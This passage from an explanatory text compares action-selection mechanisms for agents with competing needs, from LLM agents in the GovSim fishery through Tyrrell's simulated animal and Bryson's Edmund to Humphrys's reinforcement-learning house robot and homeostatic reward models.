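These failures give Kuipers's argument only partial support. His robots overfish because they correctly calculate what serves each of them, whereas a language model may overfish because it misjudges how fast the fish recover or how much the others will take. An experimenter could separate these causes by asking each agent to predict next month's stock before it chooses its catch. GovSim also measures success mainly by whether the resource lasts, so it doesn't test how a group should choose between two sustainable plans when its members weigh the present against the future differently.

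Some models do manage the fishery. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 sustained the resource about as well as GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o-mini failed in the fishery but succeeded when the agents had to remove harmful rubbish instead of sharing fish. The study attributes such differences to how the task presents the resource, though one task may also be easier than the other. Either way, a designer who sees agents cooperate over one shared resource can't assume they will cooperate over another.

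## A simulated zebra and rival ways of choosing its next action

In the early 1990s Toby Tyrrell, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, built a simulation of one agent with many needs, unlike the fishing simulations, in which several agents share one resource. Tyrrell was studying action selection, which means choosing one action at each moment when several motives favor different ones. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) introduces the problem with a zebra that could graze, walk to a water hole or stand still so that a nearby predator doesn't notice it. Tyrrell wanted to compare the mechanisms that biologists and roboticists had proposed for action selection, most of which had not yet been implemented.

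The animal he simulated is less specific than a zebra. It is a solitary male that sleeps in a den, eats fruit, cereals and small prey, and has to stay alive long enough to mate.

### A short life with too many needs

The animal lives on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. At each time step it performs one of 35 actions, such as drinking, cleaning itself, freezing or walking in one of eight directions. A day lasts 500 steps, and the animal dies of old age within ten days if nothing else kills it first. Its health starts at 1, and it dies when its health reaches 0. A shortage of water does little harm at first but soon becomes dangerous. The animal loses 0.04 of its health when its water level is 0.2, 0.36 when the level is 0.1, and all of it when the level is 0. If a predator catches the animal, it has about a one-in-three chance of losing at least 0.3 of its health.

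The animal senses its water level, temperature and other bodily variables fairly accurately, but it can see at most three squares away. Plants block its view, it sees nothing beyond its own square at night, and it sometimes perceives a predator that isn't there. It can remember up to 100 features of its surroundings, such as pools and fruit trees. But its estimate of its position gets worse as it walks away from places it knows, so it may be unable to find its den at dusk.

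Tyrrell estimated how much time the animal must spend on each need to keep the resulting harm small. Sleeping in the den takes 33 per cent of its time, watching for and avoiding predators 30 per cent, getting water 15 per cent and getting food 10 per cent. With the smaller needs included, the total is 109 per cent, not counting mating. The animal therefore has to neglect something, unless it can find actions that serve two needs at once.

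A simulated animal's score is the number of times it mates before it dies, which stands for its genetic fitness. Real animals can also pass on their genes by helping relatives, but Tyrrell left relatives out because he would have had to put an arbitrary value on that help and make assumptions about how the relatives behave.

Luck strongly affects the score because each run places food, water and hazards at random. With one mechanism, the average score was 6.44 and the standard deviation, which measures how much individual lives differ, was 6.42. Tyrrell calculated that he needed about 1,500 lives to be 95 per cent confident of getting within 5 per cent of the true average, and he ran about 1,650 for each mechanism. With that much variation, the average scores of two mechanisms must differ by about 0.44 matings before chance is an unlikely explanation. He also repeated the tests in three altered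 worlds, which changed how the animal perceives, navigates or moves, in case a mechanism did well only because it suited the first world.

### A predator beside the pool

None of the mechanisms learns from experience. We can compare them by imagining a thirsty zebra on open ground. There is a pool two squares east with a predator beside it, another pool to the south, and nothing useful to the west.

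The drive model gives each need a strength, picks the strongest and then chooses an action for that need alone. Tyrrell set the strength of thirst at roughly

0.95 × (water deficit + water deficit × signal from the best pool).

If the deficit is 0.6 and the signal is 0.5, the strength is about 0.86. If the animal sees the predator clearly at this distance, escape has a strength of 0.99, so the animal runs west, directly away from the predator. If it sees the predator only dimly, escape has a strength of at most 0.4, so the animal walks east to drink beside the predator. It doesn't go south in either case.

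The ethologist Konrad Lorenz compared each kind of motivation to water collecting in a tank. The tank fills at a steady rate, an outside stimulus helps to open its valve, and performing the behaviour drains it. Suppose an animal is near a pool and a predator. Its drinking tank contributes 0.6 and the pool adds 0.5, for a total of 1.1. If its escape tank contributes 0.5 and the predator adds 0.8, escape totals 1.3 and the animal flees. But if it has just fled and the escape tank is down to 0.1, escape totals only 0.9, and the animal goes to drink although the predator is as close as before. *Defining the Action Selection Problem* (Tyrrell, 1992) gives another case that the model can't handle, in which an animal's temperature rises suddenly after exertion, as it may, but a tank that fills at a constant rate can't reflect this.

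Niko Tinbergen, another ethologist, proposed a hierarchy in which activation flows from general nodes, such as one for reproduction, down to particular actions. Gates along the way open only when the animal meets a relevant stimulus, and the nodes at each level generally compete until one wins. Tyrrell thought the description too ambiguous to program, so he tested a generic hierarchy of decisions instead. With such a hierarchy, the animal would first choose escape over drinking, then running over freezing, and then a direction. Thirst doesn't affect the choice of direction, so the animal runs west.

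The computer scientist Pattie Maes designed a network without levels. Each node represents a behaviour and lists the conditions it requires, those it tends to bring about and those it tends to undo. Thirst activates the drinking node, which can't run if there is no water in the animal's square. The drinking node then passes activation back to the node for approaching water, which could bring about the missing condition. Facts about the surroundings also activate the behaviours they make possible, and nodes inhibit others that would undo their conditions. The network runs the most active node whose conditions are all met and whose activation is above a threshold. If there is no such node, it lowers the threshold by 10 per cent and tries again.

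In the example, fleeing competes with approaching water, and the winner depends partly on how the designer weights motives against facts. If fleeing wins, thirst again doesn't influence which way the zebra flees. The network also represents facts about the surroundings only as true or false, so a large pool has no advantage over a puddle.

Rosenblatt and Payton (1989) designed their network for robots. Every motive passes a positive or negative preference for each action down through the network, which picks a winner only at the level of actions. The table shows invented preferences for the thirsty animal.

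| Action | Preference from thirst | Preference from escape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move east, to the pool with the predator | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Move south, to the other pool | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Move west | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Freeze | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving south is a compromise action, which serves several motives reasonably well but isn't the best action for any one of them. It has the highest sum, although thirst alone would send the animal east and escape alone would send it west.

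*Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, by Bryson, summarises three ways Tyrrell extended this network. He reduced the preference for distant or uncertain rewards, so the animal might run west rather than head for a pool it barely remembers. He penalised preparatory actions, such as approaching food, relative to actions that meet a need directly, such as eating it. He also replaced the simple sum, in which several weak preferences can outweigh a strong one, with a rule that accounts separately for the strongest preference for an action and the strongest against it.

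Adding preferences can still miss some compromises. If moving south scored only 0.3 for thirst and 0.2 for escape, its sum would be 0.5 and the zebra would run west. A weighted sum ruled out the care robot's slow walk towards the charger in the same way. The designer also has to supply a common scale for thirst and danger before the preferences can be added.

### What the extended network gained

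Tyrrell's extended network scored higher than every other mechanism he tested. It averaged 8.09 matings in the standard world, compared with 6.44 for the drive model. Its lead over the drive model was about 10 per cent in the world with altered perception, 27 per cent with altered navigation and 52 per cent with altered movement. Maes's network did much worse. Bryson reports that a program that only looked for mates and courted them scored just over 2, which was better than Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network.

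In his 1992 paper, Tyrrell had explained the weakness of most of the mechanisms. The drive model and those of Lorenz, Tinbergen and Maes first choose the most important need and then the best action for it. By then they have discarded the information about which of the remaining actions would better serve the other needs. This is especially wasteful when the most urgent need only rules something out. An animal beside a cliff must not step towards it, but it can safely go in several other directions, one of which may lead to food. A mechanism that considers only the cliff moves the animal directly away from it.

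The explanation is plausible, and a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores don't show how much of the lead comes from compromise actions, because the extended network also handles distance and uncertainty differently from the drive model. A cleaner test would keep everything else in the network the same and let only the strongest motive influence the final choice.

The network had another advantage, since Tyrrell designed the extension after seeing how the other mechanisms failed in the same environment. He tried to be fair by spending about as long adjusting each mechanism. He had first tried to automate this with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary the settings and select the best, but they didn't work. Scores were too noisy, some mechanisms had several hundred settings, and the right value for one setting depended on the others. For example, if ten drives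 become twice as strong, the rest must as well, or the animal will neglect them. He therefore adjusted every mechanism by hand, so a low score may reflect poor settings rather than a poor design.

Tyrrell also had no perfect score for comparison. The best policy is well defined when policies are judged by matings, but finding it would require working backwards from the animal's death through about 10<sup>100</sup> possible states. According to Bryson, he still recommended his network as nearly optimal. His thesis says that the simulated environment, like a canary in a coal mine, warns of a fault but doesn't prove that there is one. He therefore thought a difference in scores meant little until someone traced it to a feature that would also matter outside the simulation.

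### A hierarchy that ignores most of its motives

Joanna Bryson used Tyrrell's code to test whether an animal needs to consider all its motives at once. Her program, Edmund, keeps a list of activities in order of priority. At every step it goes down the list and picks the first activity whose trigger conditions hold. Fleeing comes first, followed by mating, returning home in the evening, looking around, using food or water, exploring and sleeping. After returning home or looking around runs, it drops out for several steps so that activities below it can run. At the pool, Edmund would make the animal flee as soon as it saw the predator, regardless of its thirst.

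The table gives the average number of matings in Tyrrell's four worlds, and in versions of them where Bryson made food much scarcer.

| World | Tyrrell's network | Edmund | Tyrrell's network, scarce food | Edmund, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.09 | 9.12 | 4.77 | 8.17 |
| Altered perception | 3.61 | 4.02 | 2.46 | 3.56 |
| Altered navigation | 8.16 | 9.67 | 4.56 | 10.79 |
| Altered movement | 13.38 | 11.23 | 12.53 | 10.74 |

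Edmund did significantly better than Tyrrell's network in three of the four original worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. Its overall lead in those worlds was not statistically significant, but it had a significant lead when food was scarce. Tyrrell's network therefore fell well short of the best possible score in at least one world.

Edmund is also much simpler than Tyrrell's network. It has 26 numerical thresholds, only six of which needed unusual values, while the network has 264 weights. Bryson argues that Edmund did well because of this simplicity. An agent that ignores some information may miss a few good actions, but its designer has a better chance of getting the rest of the program right.

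The comparison has its own weaknesses. Bryson developed Edmund by watching it fail in this environment and correcting the faults. She then ran 4,400 trials with random values for six thresholds and kept the best set, which raised the average score by 25 per cent. When Edmund still lost in the world with altered movement, she examined that world's code and revised the program again. The scarce-food worlds are a better test, because neither program seems to have been adjusted for them. But in the world with altered navigation, Edmund mated more often when food was scarce than when it was plentiful, which suggests it still spent too much time feeding in the original one.

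Edmund does make some compromises. It used to run into cliffs and other animals while chasing mates, so Bryson made it account for these dangers when picking a direction. The program selects a single activity, but within that activity it can choose a route that also serves another need. Tyrrell's cliff example calls for this kind of compromise. Edmund's success therefore shows that an animal can do well without combining all its motives at every step, but not that such compromises are useless.

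### How much a compromise is worth

Frederick Crabbe studied compromise actions more directly in *Compromise Strategies for Action Selection* (2007), where he compared agents that could compromise with agents that couldn't. Even the best compromises brought surprisingly little benefit in his experiments. He suggested that compromise matters less in choosing single movements than in choosing larger activities.

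The gain from a compromise can be small. An animal might need fruit from one of two bushes, one 10 metres north and the other 10 metres east, when a rival may strip one of them. If the animal heads north-east for 3 metres before choosing a bush, the whole trip is about 11.2 metres. If it goes straight north, the trip is 10 metres when the fruit is still there. But if it finds after 3 metres that the northern bush is bare, it has to turn towards the eastern one, and the trip comes to about 13.4 metres. The compromise is therefore shorter on average only if the chance of losing the northern bush in those first 3 metres is above about one in three.

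With the two pools, going south gave the thirsty animal both water and safety, but with the bushes, going north-east only postpones a choice. A compromise is most useful when one action meets two needs, or when one need leaves several directions open.

An agent also has to stay with an activity long enough to benefit from it. Tyrrell's first version of the drive model based hunger and thirst only on the animal's deficits. The animal moved back and forth between food and water, much as the mining robot did under the cue-deficit rule, and it walked past good pools whenever some other drive was slightly stronger. Tyrrell fixed this by adding a signal from nearby food and water that gets stronger as the animal approaches.

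Tyrrell describes another remedy, which Ludlow proposed in 1980. Each activity inhibits its rivals by slightly more than its own strength. If the animal is eating with a strength of 0.5 and the inhibition is 1.2 times as strong, thirst must exceed 0.6 before the animal switches to drinking. *Action-Selection in Hamsterdam* (Blumberg, 1994) combines this inhibition with fatigue in simulated creatures. A creature gradually loses interest in what it is doing, so even a strong motive eventually gives way. The losing activities can also send the winner recommendations about how to act, which preserves some of the information that a strict hierarchy discards.

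Persistence is a disadvantage when an interruption is urgent. Bryson found that Edmund's animal often perceived predators that weren't there. If it gave these sightings too much priority, it kept breaking off its pursuit of mates, and if it gave them too little, it died young and had fewer chances to mate. No rule about persistence could set this balance without some measure of how much a lost mating matters compared with a shorter life.

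### Matings as the measure

Tyrrell's score provides that measure, and a different one could change the results. Bryson's program that only pursued mates beat Maes's network on matings, but its animals lived for less than half a day on average, so it would do very poorly on a score based on lifespan. Tyrrell found that an animal with the drive model mated most often when it spent about 14 per cent of its time on reproduction. Animals that spent less time on it tended to live longer and mate less. If lifespan were the score, the best share would presumably be close to zero.

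The average number of matings also doesn't measure risk. A breeder who has only one animal and needs at least one litter should prefer 8 matings in every life to 18 in half of all lives and none in the rest, even though the second option has a higher average.

Even the ranking of the two best programs depends on how much each world counts. If all four original worlds count equally, Edmund averages 8.51 matings and Tyrrell's network 8.31. If the world with altered movement counts twice, the network averages 9.32 and Edmund 9.05. Someone designing for a known habitat could weight the worlds by how closely they resemble it, but the simulation gives no reason to prefer one set of weights.

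The comparison is still useful to a designer who doesn't care about matings. It exposed faults such as dithering and walking past water, which would harm an agent under almost any sensible score. Choosing between two programs that avoid those faults is harder. The designer of a care robot, for example, would have to replace matings with some count of falls, late doses of medicine and flat batteries, and a program that did better on one might do worse on another.

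## A household robot with a separate learner for each task

The computer scientist Mark Humphrys wanted a robot to learn the kind of numbers that Tyrrell had set by hand. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996), he gave a simulated house robot a separate learner for each task and compared ways of resolving conflicts between the learners. His 1997 Cambridge thesis of the same title describes the experiments in more detail.

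The robot moves around a house of 15 by 15 squares. It picks up dirt, returns to a plug to recharge and empty its bag, watches strangers, keeps out of the family's way and puts out fires by moving onto them. People cross the house at random, dropping dirt, and the robot has to get close to someone to tell whether they are family. At each step, a fire has a 1-in-70 chance of starting. The robot senses the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it can move to one of the eight neighbouring squares or stay still.

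Humphrys judged the robot by a global score, which adds up these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot puts out a fire | +5 |
| The robot picks up dirt | +1 |
| The robot arrives at the plug | +0.1 |
| The robot gets in the way of the family | −1 |
| A stranger is in the house unseen | −0.1 per step |
| A fire is burning | −0.1 per step |
| The fire is large | a further −0.5 per step |

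Humphrys had accidentally written another version of this score that gave 1 point for arriving at the plug. The best strategy was then to jump in and out of the plug non-stop. Arriving on every second step would earn 50 points per 100 steps, before any penalties.

### One learner for everything

Humphrys used Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. For each state *x* and action *a*, the learner keeps a value *Q*(*x*, *a*). This is its estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. When an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state *y*, the learner moves its estimate towards

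*r* + γ × (the highest *Q* of any action in *y*),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.6 in these experiments. Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for picking up dirt. Ignoring any later dirt, a move that reaches the dirt is worth 1, the move before it is worth 0.6 and the one before that 0.36. The learner can therefore find a route to the dirt although nobody has told it which moves are right.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best policy if the learner stores every value in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and faces a Markov decision process. The house robot can distinguish 1.2 million states and has nine actions, so its table would hold 10.8 million values. The table would have taken about 40 megabytes, which was impractical on Humphrys's computer, and the robot would have had to try each action in each state several times. Humphrys used neural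 networks to estimate the values instead, so the proof no longer applied.

A single learner that received the global score as its reward earned 6.285 points per 100 steps. A program that Humphrys wrote by hand earned 8.612. It dealt with fires, people, a full bag and dirt in strict order of priority, so it never went out of its way to pick up dirt while it could see a person.

### Choosing which learner to obey

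Humphrys next tried a design by Long-Ji Lin, in which several learners each propose an action and a controller picks one of them to obey. He used five learners, one each for dirt, the plug, strangers, family and fire. Each had its own simple reward and sensed only what it needed. The plug learner, for example, sensed only the plug's direction, which has ten possible values, so its table had just 90 entries. The controller used Q-learning to find out which learner to obey in each state, with the global score as its reward. This robot earned 13.641 points, but its controller still had to handle all 1.2 million states.

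He then removed the controller and made the learners compete. He added three more, for moving into open space, following walls and identifying people. Each learner proposes its best action with a number attached, and the robot takes the action with the highest number.

Under the "most to gain" rule, the number is the *Q* value of the learner's own best action. Under W-learning, it is an estimate, called *W*, of how much the learner loses when the robot takes another learner's action. Each time this happens, the learner moves *W* towards the value it predicted minus the value it got.

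For example, suppose the robot is next to some dirt, so the dirt learner expects a reward of 1. If the robot moves away, leaving the dirt two moves off, the dirt learner gets nothing now and its best next move is worth 0.6. Discounting this by 0.6 gives 0.36, so the learner has lost 0.64. If the other learner's route crosses the dirt, the dirt learner loses nothing and doesn't need to compete. In Humphrys's best W-learning robot, the learner that identified people almost always let the stranger learner take control, which also approached people it didn't recognise.

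The learner in control doesn't update its *W*. It loses nothing when the robot takes the action it suggests, so updating would push its *W* towards zero until another learner took over, and control would keep switching between learners.

### Where the rules disagree

Humphrys illustrates the difference between the rules with two learners and two actions. The robot can go straight to a stranger or make a small detour to pick up some dirt.

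| Learner | Go straight | Make the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 1.1 | 1 |
| Dirt | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The stranger learner has the most to gain, 1.1 against the dirt learner's 0.9, so under that rule the robot goes straight. Under W-learning it makes the detour, because the dirt learner would lose 0.9 if the robot went straight, while the stranger learner would lose only 0.1 from the detour. A robot that chose the action with the greatest total value would also make the detour.

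A designer could correct the "most to gain" rule in this state by raising the dirt learner's reward by a third, but that could make the rule do worse in other states. Here, the learner's 0.9 would become 1.2, and the robot would make the detour. In another state, the values may be reversed, so that a small detour from the dirt would let the robot see a stranger. The larger reward would then make the dirt learner even more likely to win and keep the robot from making the detour.

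Choosing the action with the greatest total value can also conflict with W-learning. In another of Humphrys's examples, one learner values an action at 10 and the alternative at 0, while six others value them at 3 and 5. The totals are 28 and 30, so a robot that maximizes the total chooses the alternative, even if the first learner can then never reach its goal. W-learning prevents this because it compares individual losses, and the first learner's loss of 10 is larger than any other learner's loss of 2, however many learners lose 2.

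Protecting a single learner this way can make the others lose more in total than it saves. Humphrys gives a case in which W-learning may save one learner from losing 1 by making three others lose 1 each. He expects such cases to be rare, because different learners' emergencies seldom coincide. That expectation is reasonable for dirt and strangers, but a large fire could threaten several tasks at once.

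### Settling the dispute at each step

All the learners in the house robot choose among the same nine actions, so each can look up its own value for an action another learner proposes. Negotiated W-learning uses these values to settle each conflict immediately. It starts with a randomly chosen leader and a threshold of zero. The learner that would lose most from the leader's action becomes the new leader if its loss exceeds the threshold, and that loss becomes the new threshold. This repeats until no learner can replace the leader. With eight learners, the process can take up to nine rounds, but in a run of about 40,000 steps the average was 2.3 and the maximum was five.

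The result can depend on which learner leads first. Suppose the dirt learner would lose 3 if the stranger learner chose the action, the stranger learner would lose 9 if the fire learner chose, and there are no other losses. If the stranger learner leads first, the dirt learner takes over and keeps control, and no learner loses anything. If the fire learner leads first, the stranger learner takes over because it would otherwise lose 9. The dirt learner's loss of 3 is then too small to displace the stranger learner, so the dirt learner loses 3, even though its own choice of action would have caused no losses.

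Humphrys proposes a version that avoids this by checking every action and choosing the one whose largest loss to any learner is smallest. It can also choose an action that no learner scores highest, such as the care robot's slow walk towards the charger, which no weighted sum selects. The walk falls 5 short of the best available score on each motive, while every other action falls at least 7 short on some motive. Humphrys didn't test this version.

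### The scores

The table gives the best score Humphrys found for each method and the number of values the method would have to store in tables. He used neural networks in place of the largest tables. The storage figure for the controller assumes eight learners. With the five he used, it would be about 6 million.

| Method | Values to store | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One learner for everything | 10,800,000 | 6.285 |
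| Hand-written hierarchy | none | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each learner using its own senses | 1,600 | 13.446 |
| Controller that picks a learner | 9,601,440 | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each learner's *W* using all the senses | 9,601,440 | 14.871 |
| Most to gain | 1,440 | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 1,440 | 18.212 |
| Greatest total | 1,440 | not tested |

"Most to gain" did better than both versions of W-learning that learn *W* from experience, despite its mistake in the two-action example. Humphrys attributes this to the house rarely presenting such a choice. Nearly every task consists of moving in some direction, so if two moves have almost the same value for the stranger learner, they are probably in similar directions. Their values for the dirt learner will then be close too, and its 0 for going straight becomes something like 0.8. Both actions then have a total value of 1.9, so "most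 to gain" loses nothing overall by going straight.

The two versions of W-learning also estimated loss inaccurately. When each learner used only its own senses, the fire learner had the same *W* whether or not there was dirt in the opposite direction. The version that used all the senses could tell these situations apart, but Humphrys trained it by putting random learners in control. Each *W* therefore reflected the average loss under all the other learners, not under the one most likely to win. Negotiated W-learning removes both inaccuracies, and it beat "most to gain" by nearly three points while storing no more values.

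Dividing the work mainly made it easier to learn. If the house were a true Markov decision process, a single learner with a full table and unlimited practice would do at least as well as any of the others. The large gap between the single learner and the others is therefore not evidence that one reward can't express the robot's goals. A present-day computer could easily hold the full table, so repeating the experiment with that table would show how much of the gap came from the neural network.

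The comparison also favoured the methods without a controller. For each of them, a genetic algorithm tried up to about 1,800 combinations of reward sizes and kept the one with the best global score. Humphrys ran no such search for the single learner or the controller, though he did adjust their neural networks. He admits this looks unfair, but says he needed the search to compare all the methods on the same scale. The highest of so many noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. Testing the winning combinations again in new houses would have given a fairer estimate.

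### Who decides how much a fire matters

The size of a learner's reward determines how often it wins. If the fire learner gets 1 for putting out a fire instead of 0.1, it proposes the same actions but its losses are ten times as large. The table shows some of the reward sizes the search selected.

| Learner | W-learning, own senses | Most to gain | Negotiated W-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
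| Fire | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Strangers | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Family | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

These numbers don't measure how much each task matters. The global score gives five times as many points for putting out a fire as for picking up dirt, yet the fire learner has a smaller reward than the dirt learner in two of the three columns.

The rule for settling disputes also affects the reward sizes. The family learner gets its reward on every step unless a family member is in its way. With a discount factor of 0.6, a reward on every step adds up to 2.5 times its size. A family learner with a reward of 0.67 would therefore have about 1.7 to gain in an empty room, and could overrule a fire learner with about 1 to gain from putting out a fire. This probably helps explain why the search cut the reward to 0.08 under the "most to gain" rule. W-learning doesn't have this problem, because a reward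 the learner gets whatever the robot does cancels out when it calculates its loss.

The global score doesn't settle conflicts between the learners, but Humphrys used it in the search that set their rewards. He therefore decided how to weigh fires against dirt when he wrote the score, and the search turned that decision into eight reward sizes. He suggests that a designer could instead watch the robot, without writing a score, and raise the reward of any learner whose task it neglects. She would still have to judge whether a cleaner floor was worth a slower response to fires.

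Humphrys likens choosing the greatest total to simple majority rule, and W-learning to a liberal democracy that protects minorities. These rules use the sizes of the learners' values as well as their order, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the values must be in a common unit, as Ingrid's and Tomas's utilities had to be when the planner compared them.

Humphrys adapts a method from John Grefenstette that multiplies the learners' values. Like Nash's rule for bargaining, it doesn't require a common unit. In the two-action example, the products are 0 for going straight and 0.9 for the detour. But with this method, the designer couldn't make fires matter more by raising the fire learner's reward, and any learner could veto an action by valuing it at zero.

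The robot can also get a high total score while neglecting a task completely. Humphrys wanted every task to get some attention, and he acknowledges that his global score doesn't reflect this. The plug learner's reward was only 0.01 under both W-learning with separate senses and negotiated W-learning. Under W-learning with separate senses, the robot still passed the plug quite often because other learners brought it there. Recharging was hardly a need in this simulation, since the robot didn't sense a battery level and the score had no penalty for running out of power.

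### Learners that expect to stay in control

Each learner calculates its values as if it will choose all of the robot's later moves, which is often false. Suppose the dirt learner can collect 1 on this move, or 0.6 if it has to wait a step. Three other learners each have a reward two moves further away, which they value at 0.36 if the robot sets off now and about 0.22 if it doesn't. If the same first move leads towards all three rewards, its total value across the four learners is 1.68, against about 1.65 for picking up the dirt, so a robot that maximises the total turns away from the dirt. If the three rewards then lie in different directions, the robot may turn away from each one in the same way as it gets close, and could keep choosing the greatest total without ever collecting anything.

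W-learning does better here. The dirt learner would lose 0.4 and each of the others about 0.14, so the robot picks up the dirt. A learner's potential loss also grows as the robot nears that learner's reward, from 0.14 at three moves away to 0.24 at two and 0.4 at one. The learner in control therefore tends to stay in control until it has finished, which keeps the robot from dithering as the mining robot did.

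But W-learning doesn't remove the false assumption. Suppose some dirt lies beyond a family member who is standing in a corridor. The dirt learner may win the first move, but then the family learner may take over and turn the robot back. Q-learning always uses the value of the best next action, even if the robot takes a different one, so the dirt learner won't lower its estimate and the robot could make the same useless trip again and again.

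Other researchers tested similar designs in the 1990s. According to Humphrys, Steven Whitehead and colleagues at the University of Rochester found in 1993 that choosing the action with the greatest total value across learners worked about as well as obeying the learner with the most to gain, and that both methods beat a single learner. They also discussed using a model to predict which learner the robot would obey next and where that would lead. Later experiments on agents with "multiple selves" also gave each need its own learner.

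Humphrys also considers having each learner's reward estimates account for how often the robot would follow that learner's choices. The dirt learner's estimates would then reflect how rarely it gets past the family member. But its values would depend on all the other learners, and it would have to relearn them whenever the designer changed any learner's reward. In his experiments, the learners practised once for 300,000 steps, and the search then multiplied their values by each new reward size. Repeating that practice for each of 1,800 combinations of reward sizes would have taken 540 million steps.

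A simpler remedy is to leave each learner in control for a minimum number of steps. Each could then finish more of what it starts, but if a fire broke out, the robot might have to keep collecting dirt until those steps were over.

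## Artificial agents that keep several needs within bounds

Humphrys's house robot got the same reward for reaching its plug whether it had just recharged or had worked all day. A meal is worth more to an animal that is hungry, and can harm one that is full. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines a reward that changes in this way.

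Their agent has a set point for each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, which is the level at which its body should hold that variable. Its drive measures how far the variables are from their set points. If the sizes of the deviations are *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the drive is

*D* = (*d*<sub>1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + …)<sup>1/*m*</sup>,

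where the modeller chooses the constants *n* and *m*. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deviations. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water, so its drive is 36 + 4 = 40. One unit of food lowers the drive to 25 + 4 = 29 and earns a reward of 11. One unit of water lowers it to 36 + 1 = 37 and earns only 3, so the animal eats first. After four units of food, both deficits are 2, and a unit of either food or water earns 3. Once a deficit is gone, another unit raises that need's share of the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1 and the animal has a reason to stop.

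The exponent *n* makes large deficits count for more. If it were 1, every unit of food or water would earn a reward of 1 until its deficit was gone, and the animal would have no reason to reduce the larger deficit first. McFarland and Sibly's squared costs, from which the cue-deficit rule follows, also made large deficits count for more.

When *m* is greater than 1, the reward for meeting one need also depends on the others. For example, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the first unit of water gives a reward of 3 if the animal isn't hungry, but only about 0.2 if it is 6 units short of food. Keramati and Gutkin favour values with *n* > *m* > 1 partly for this reason, and cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

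The formula has no explicit weights, but the units of measurement act as weights. If the modeller measures water in half-units, the water deficit becomes 4, and drinking the same amount as before lowers its square from 16 to 4. This earns 12, more than the 11 for food, so the animal now drinks first, although its body has not changed.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets an animal's exponents and set points. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mention a proposal that links the drive to an animal's chances of survival. A robot's designer could use a similar standard and give equal weight to deficits that are equally likely to disable the robot. But she would still need another way to weigh the robot's battery against a patient's safety.

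### Why the reward leads back to the set points

Without discounting, an agent's total reward depends only on its drive's starting and final levels. If the drive starts at 40 and ends at 0, the agent earns 40 regardless of how long it takes or how far it strays on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, removing the whole deficit at once earns 40, while waiting three steps first earns only about 29. Leaving the set point and returning also lowers the total reward. If the drive rises from 0 to 10 and returns to 0 on the next step, the agent loses 10 and regains only 9 after discounting.

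Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discount factor below 1, the policy that maximises the discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of the agent's drives over time. They conclude that animals need to discount rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. A designer could instead penalise the agent at every step by an amount equal to its current drive. Over a fixed lifetime, the agent would then have a reason to remove a deficit early even without discounting.

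The best policy may accept a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later, so it doesn't always serve the largest deficit first. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters gave the cue without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent also learned to warm itself at the cue, because this reduced its total deviation. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover.

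To keep several needs within bounds, an agent has to track its own levels, because the same meal can help or harm it depending on those levels. Ávila Pires and colleagues treat homeostasis as the problem of keeping several totals near their targets, and solve it by adding a running stock for each total to the agent's state. The choice of reward also matters. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour.

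Keramati and Gutkin also wanted to explain how an animal could learn to avoid fatal extremes without ever reaching them. They simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over 1,500 steps, none of 100,000 agents strayed more than 61 units from the set point, and on average they converged to it. This is encouraging, but at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 units had been fatal. The 61-unit bound comes from the simulation and is unrelated to what would kill an animal.

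Adding another source of reward changes the level at which an agent settles. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by giving very tasty food a bonus that doesn't depend on hunger. Suppose the bonus is 4 per unit of food and the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. Starting at the set point, the first unit eaten raises the drive by 1, for a net reward of 3. The second raises it by 3, for a net reward of 1, and the third raises it by 5, for a net reward of −1. The animal therefore settles 2 units above its set point. A designer who adds a bonus for work to a robot's homeostatic reward should expect a similar shift.

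### One learner for each need

A designer can train a single learner on the combined reward or, like Humphrys, give each need its own learner. Dulberg and colleagues also used separate learners. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, each part of their modular agent learned its own policy from a separate reward, and the agent could regulate several variables at once.

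*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an early report of this work, compares such an agent with a deep Q-network, a single neural network trained by Q-learning, in a grid world. The modular agent took the action with the highest total value across its learners, a rule that Humphrys considered for his house robot but didn't test. The modular agent learned faster than the single network, needed less hand-programmed exploration and coped better when the environment changed.

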